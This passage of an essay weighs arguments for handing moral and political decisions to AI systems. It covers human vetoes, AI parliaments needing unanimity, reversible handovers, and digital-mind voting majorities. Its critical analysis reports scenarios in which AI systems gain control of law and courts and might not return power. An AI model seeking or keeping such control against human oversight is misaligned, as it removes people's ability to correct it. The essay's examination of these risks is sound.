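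Distrusting human judgement completely would also undermine the argument for handing moral decisions to AI. Dale and Saad consider an ambitious debunking argument, which concludes that all our values are deeply mistaken in ways we cannot fix. Telling an AI system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, would not avoid the problem, because the decision to follow that theory is itself a moral judgement that the argument would debunk. The historical evidence of moral error also depends on human judgement. We know that past societies were wrong about slavery only because people came to judge it wrong, as some enslaved people had always known it was. This history is therefore also evidence that people can correct their moral errors.

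Bentham's Bulldog can reply that correction takes too long. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and he fears that people may soon make decisions they can never reverse. He also argues that future values will change whatever people do, unless somebody locks them in, and that without guidance they will drift towards whatever spreads best. These are good reasons to think harder now, and perhaps to use AI systems for some of the thinking, but they are weaker reasons to give the systems control, because handing control to the wrong system could be one of the irreversible decisions he fears.

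The argument that dangerous power calls for restraint also applies to machines. Persson and Savulescu worry about giving destructive power to people whose motives are no better than before. Handing the largest moral decisions to AI would give far greater power to systems whose motives nobody can adequately inspect. The handover might reduce the danger from terrorists, since a superintelligent government would be good at catching them. But if that government had a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one over a century would be about 63%. Having thousands of copies of the same system check one another wouldn't help much if they all had the same flaw.

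Refusing to hand over power also carries risks, because it leaves decisions about weapons, poverty and animals to the people who have made them badly so far. Bentham's Bulldog points out that human power can be irreversible too, and that people have sometimes kept harmful institutions going for a very long time. Anyone who demands proof that a machine is safe should therefore also consider that leaving people in charge may not be very safe. But there are other options besides a full handover and leaving everything as it is.

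A human veto is one alternative, but Bentham's Bulldog compares it to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. The beginner would block the best moves, because a brilliant sacrifice looks like a blunder. A veto does have this drawback. But we know from Carlsen's results that he plays better than a beginner, and we know that he wants to win. If there were a real chance that someone had bribed him to lose, a beginner who could stop him from giving away his queen for nothing might be useful. We know far less about an AI system's moral judgement and aims than about Carlsen's skill and his desire to win.

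Dale and Saad suggest another arrangement, a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of them agree. They imagine three copies of GPT-4, set up as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common sense. Researchers would give them invented evidence that evolution alone explains the belief that early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly bigger budget, without knowing that the person didn't exist. If the decision had to be unanimous, one vote against would prevent the killing. People could also have a veto over some or all of the parliament's decisions.

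The parliament would tend to do nothing when its members disagreed, and inaction is usually easier to correct than drastic action. Dale and Saad accept that inaction is no advantage when delay is dangerous, as in combat. Like the AI advisers discussed earlier, the systems might also share mistakes, which would make their agreement less reassuring. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests requiring agreement among models from different companies, mainly to stop any one company from seizing power. Requiring agreement is better suited to that purpose, because rival companies want different people in charge even if their models share moral blind spots.

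### Who could authorise a handover?

Some people would object to rule by machines even if the machines made better decisions. In The Hastings Center's *What Does AI Jesus Teach Us?*, Gregory Kaebnick, the bioethics institute's director of research, discusses an art installation in a Swiss church where visitors entered a confessional and talked to an animated image of Jesus that used ChatGPT. Kaebnick sees nothing wrong with using such a system to search theological texts and think more clearly, but he objects to treating it as a moral guide that does people's thinking for them.

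Kaebnick compares moral rules to democratic public policy, which is legitimate only if citizens collectively authorise it. He argues that moral rules likewise need the collective endorsement of those they apply to, and that this endorsement is meaningful only if people think about the rules and settle on them together. He also believes that people need activity and engagement to flourish, so taking part in these decisions is good for them even if a machine would decide better.

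His first argument fits decisions about how people live together, including which changes to children a society allows. It is less convincing for decisions about beings who have no say. If everyone on Earth endorsed a rule that ignored animal suffering, the rule might have democratic authority and still be terribly wrong. Adults also could not settle what they may do to children who are not born yet just by agreeing among themselves. Joint authorship can therefore explain who should make a decision, but it does not guarantee that the decision is right.

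The required endorsement would be especially hard to get if people couldn't follow the reasons. Lu thinks that a superintelligent system might be much more likely than people to discover moral facts, if there are any, but might use ethical models too abstract for people to understand. They would then have to take its conclusions on trust, and might rely on it too much. Danaher raised a concern about the legitimacy of political decisions when discussing cues that steer people's conduct. That concern would be more extreme here, because citizens could neither contest the reasons behind a law nor tell whether the system had a good reason for it.

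Bentham's Bulldog has several replies to the charge that a handover would disenfranchise people. Citizens already give most decisions to elected representatives, and few people think it wrong that children can't vote. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results. And if self-government does matter in itself, he argues, wise AI systems would leave people more control.

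Representatives are acceptable because voters choose them for a fixed term and can remove them, and because they have to live under the laws they make. The comparison with AI systems leaves this out. He recommends making an early handover reversible if possible, with a legal process like a constitutional convention by which people could take power back. But he also writes that a handover would eventually require giving AI systems control of the legal system, so the process would work only if the systems agreed to obey it. Voters likewise could not rely on an election to remove a representative who controlled the courts and the army.

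This problem remains even if democracy matters only for its results. The power to remove bad rulers is one of the main reasons democracies get better results, and it is most valuable when nobody can tell in advance whether a ruler is good. If wise AI systems would give power back, people could ask for their advice before handing any over.

His most ambitious reply concerns digital minds. If they become conscious and vastly outnumber people, he argues, denying them political rights would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. Giving them rights would lead to a handover by ordinary democratic means, since a trillion digital citizens would outvote ten billion people. He thinks such a handover would fit the liberal tradition.

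But the law protects children, his own example, from cruelty and neglect even though they can't vote. If that is acceptable, people could also protect digital minds from suffering without immediately letting them govern. This might be unjust to digital minds as capable as adult citizens, and it would depend on people taking digital minds' interests seriously, which he doubts they will. But it would avoid giving control to beings whose motives nobody had verified.

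Digital citizens would also give their makers a new way to take power. A commenter on Forethought's site argues that companies and states can rewrite AI systems in ways nobody can rewrite a person, so powerful groups would produce many digital voters to support their interests. Bentham's Bulldog answers that systems under such control presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and he supports giving power only to virtuous ones. The commenter replies that a company could make the systems virtuous to win people's trust and take control of them afterwards. This is a strong objection, because being virtuous at the handover wouldn't protect the systems from being changed later. Bentham's Bulldog's essay proposes an international project or strict regulation to prevent such power grabs, but then the handover would be only as safe as the human institutions in charge of it.

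A handover might also happen without anyone authorising it. Ministries, courts and companies could each gradually give more work to AI systems that did it better, until people made hardly any important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to one generation gradually taking over from another, but expects that people would still face specific choices, such as whether to let the systems control the law. A parliament could then require a referendum, publish the evidence about the systems and set a date for the powers to expire. Even a large majority in favour would not show that the systems judged well, and it could not consent on behalf of later generations who might be unable to reverse the decision.

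He also suggests a compromise that would avoid some of these difficulties. People would keep control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI systems decided how to use the rest of the universe for moral ends. People might well agree to this, because most care much more about what happens near them than about distant galaxies. The licensing board would presumably keep its job, because the children whose embryos it considers would live in the human part. The board would still bring human faults to its judgement of the company's edit, and he accepts that people could go on making serious moral errors in the part they control. They would also need a way to hold the AI systems to the agreement after giving them nearly everything else.
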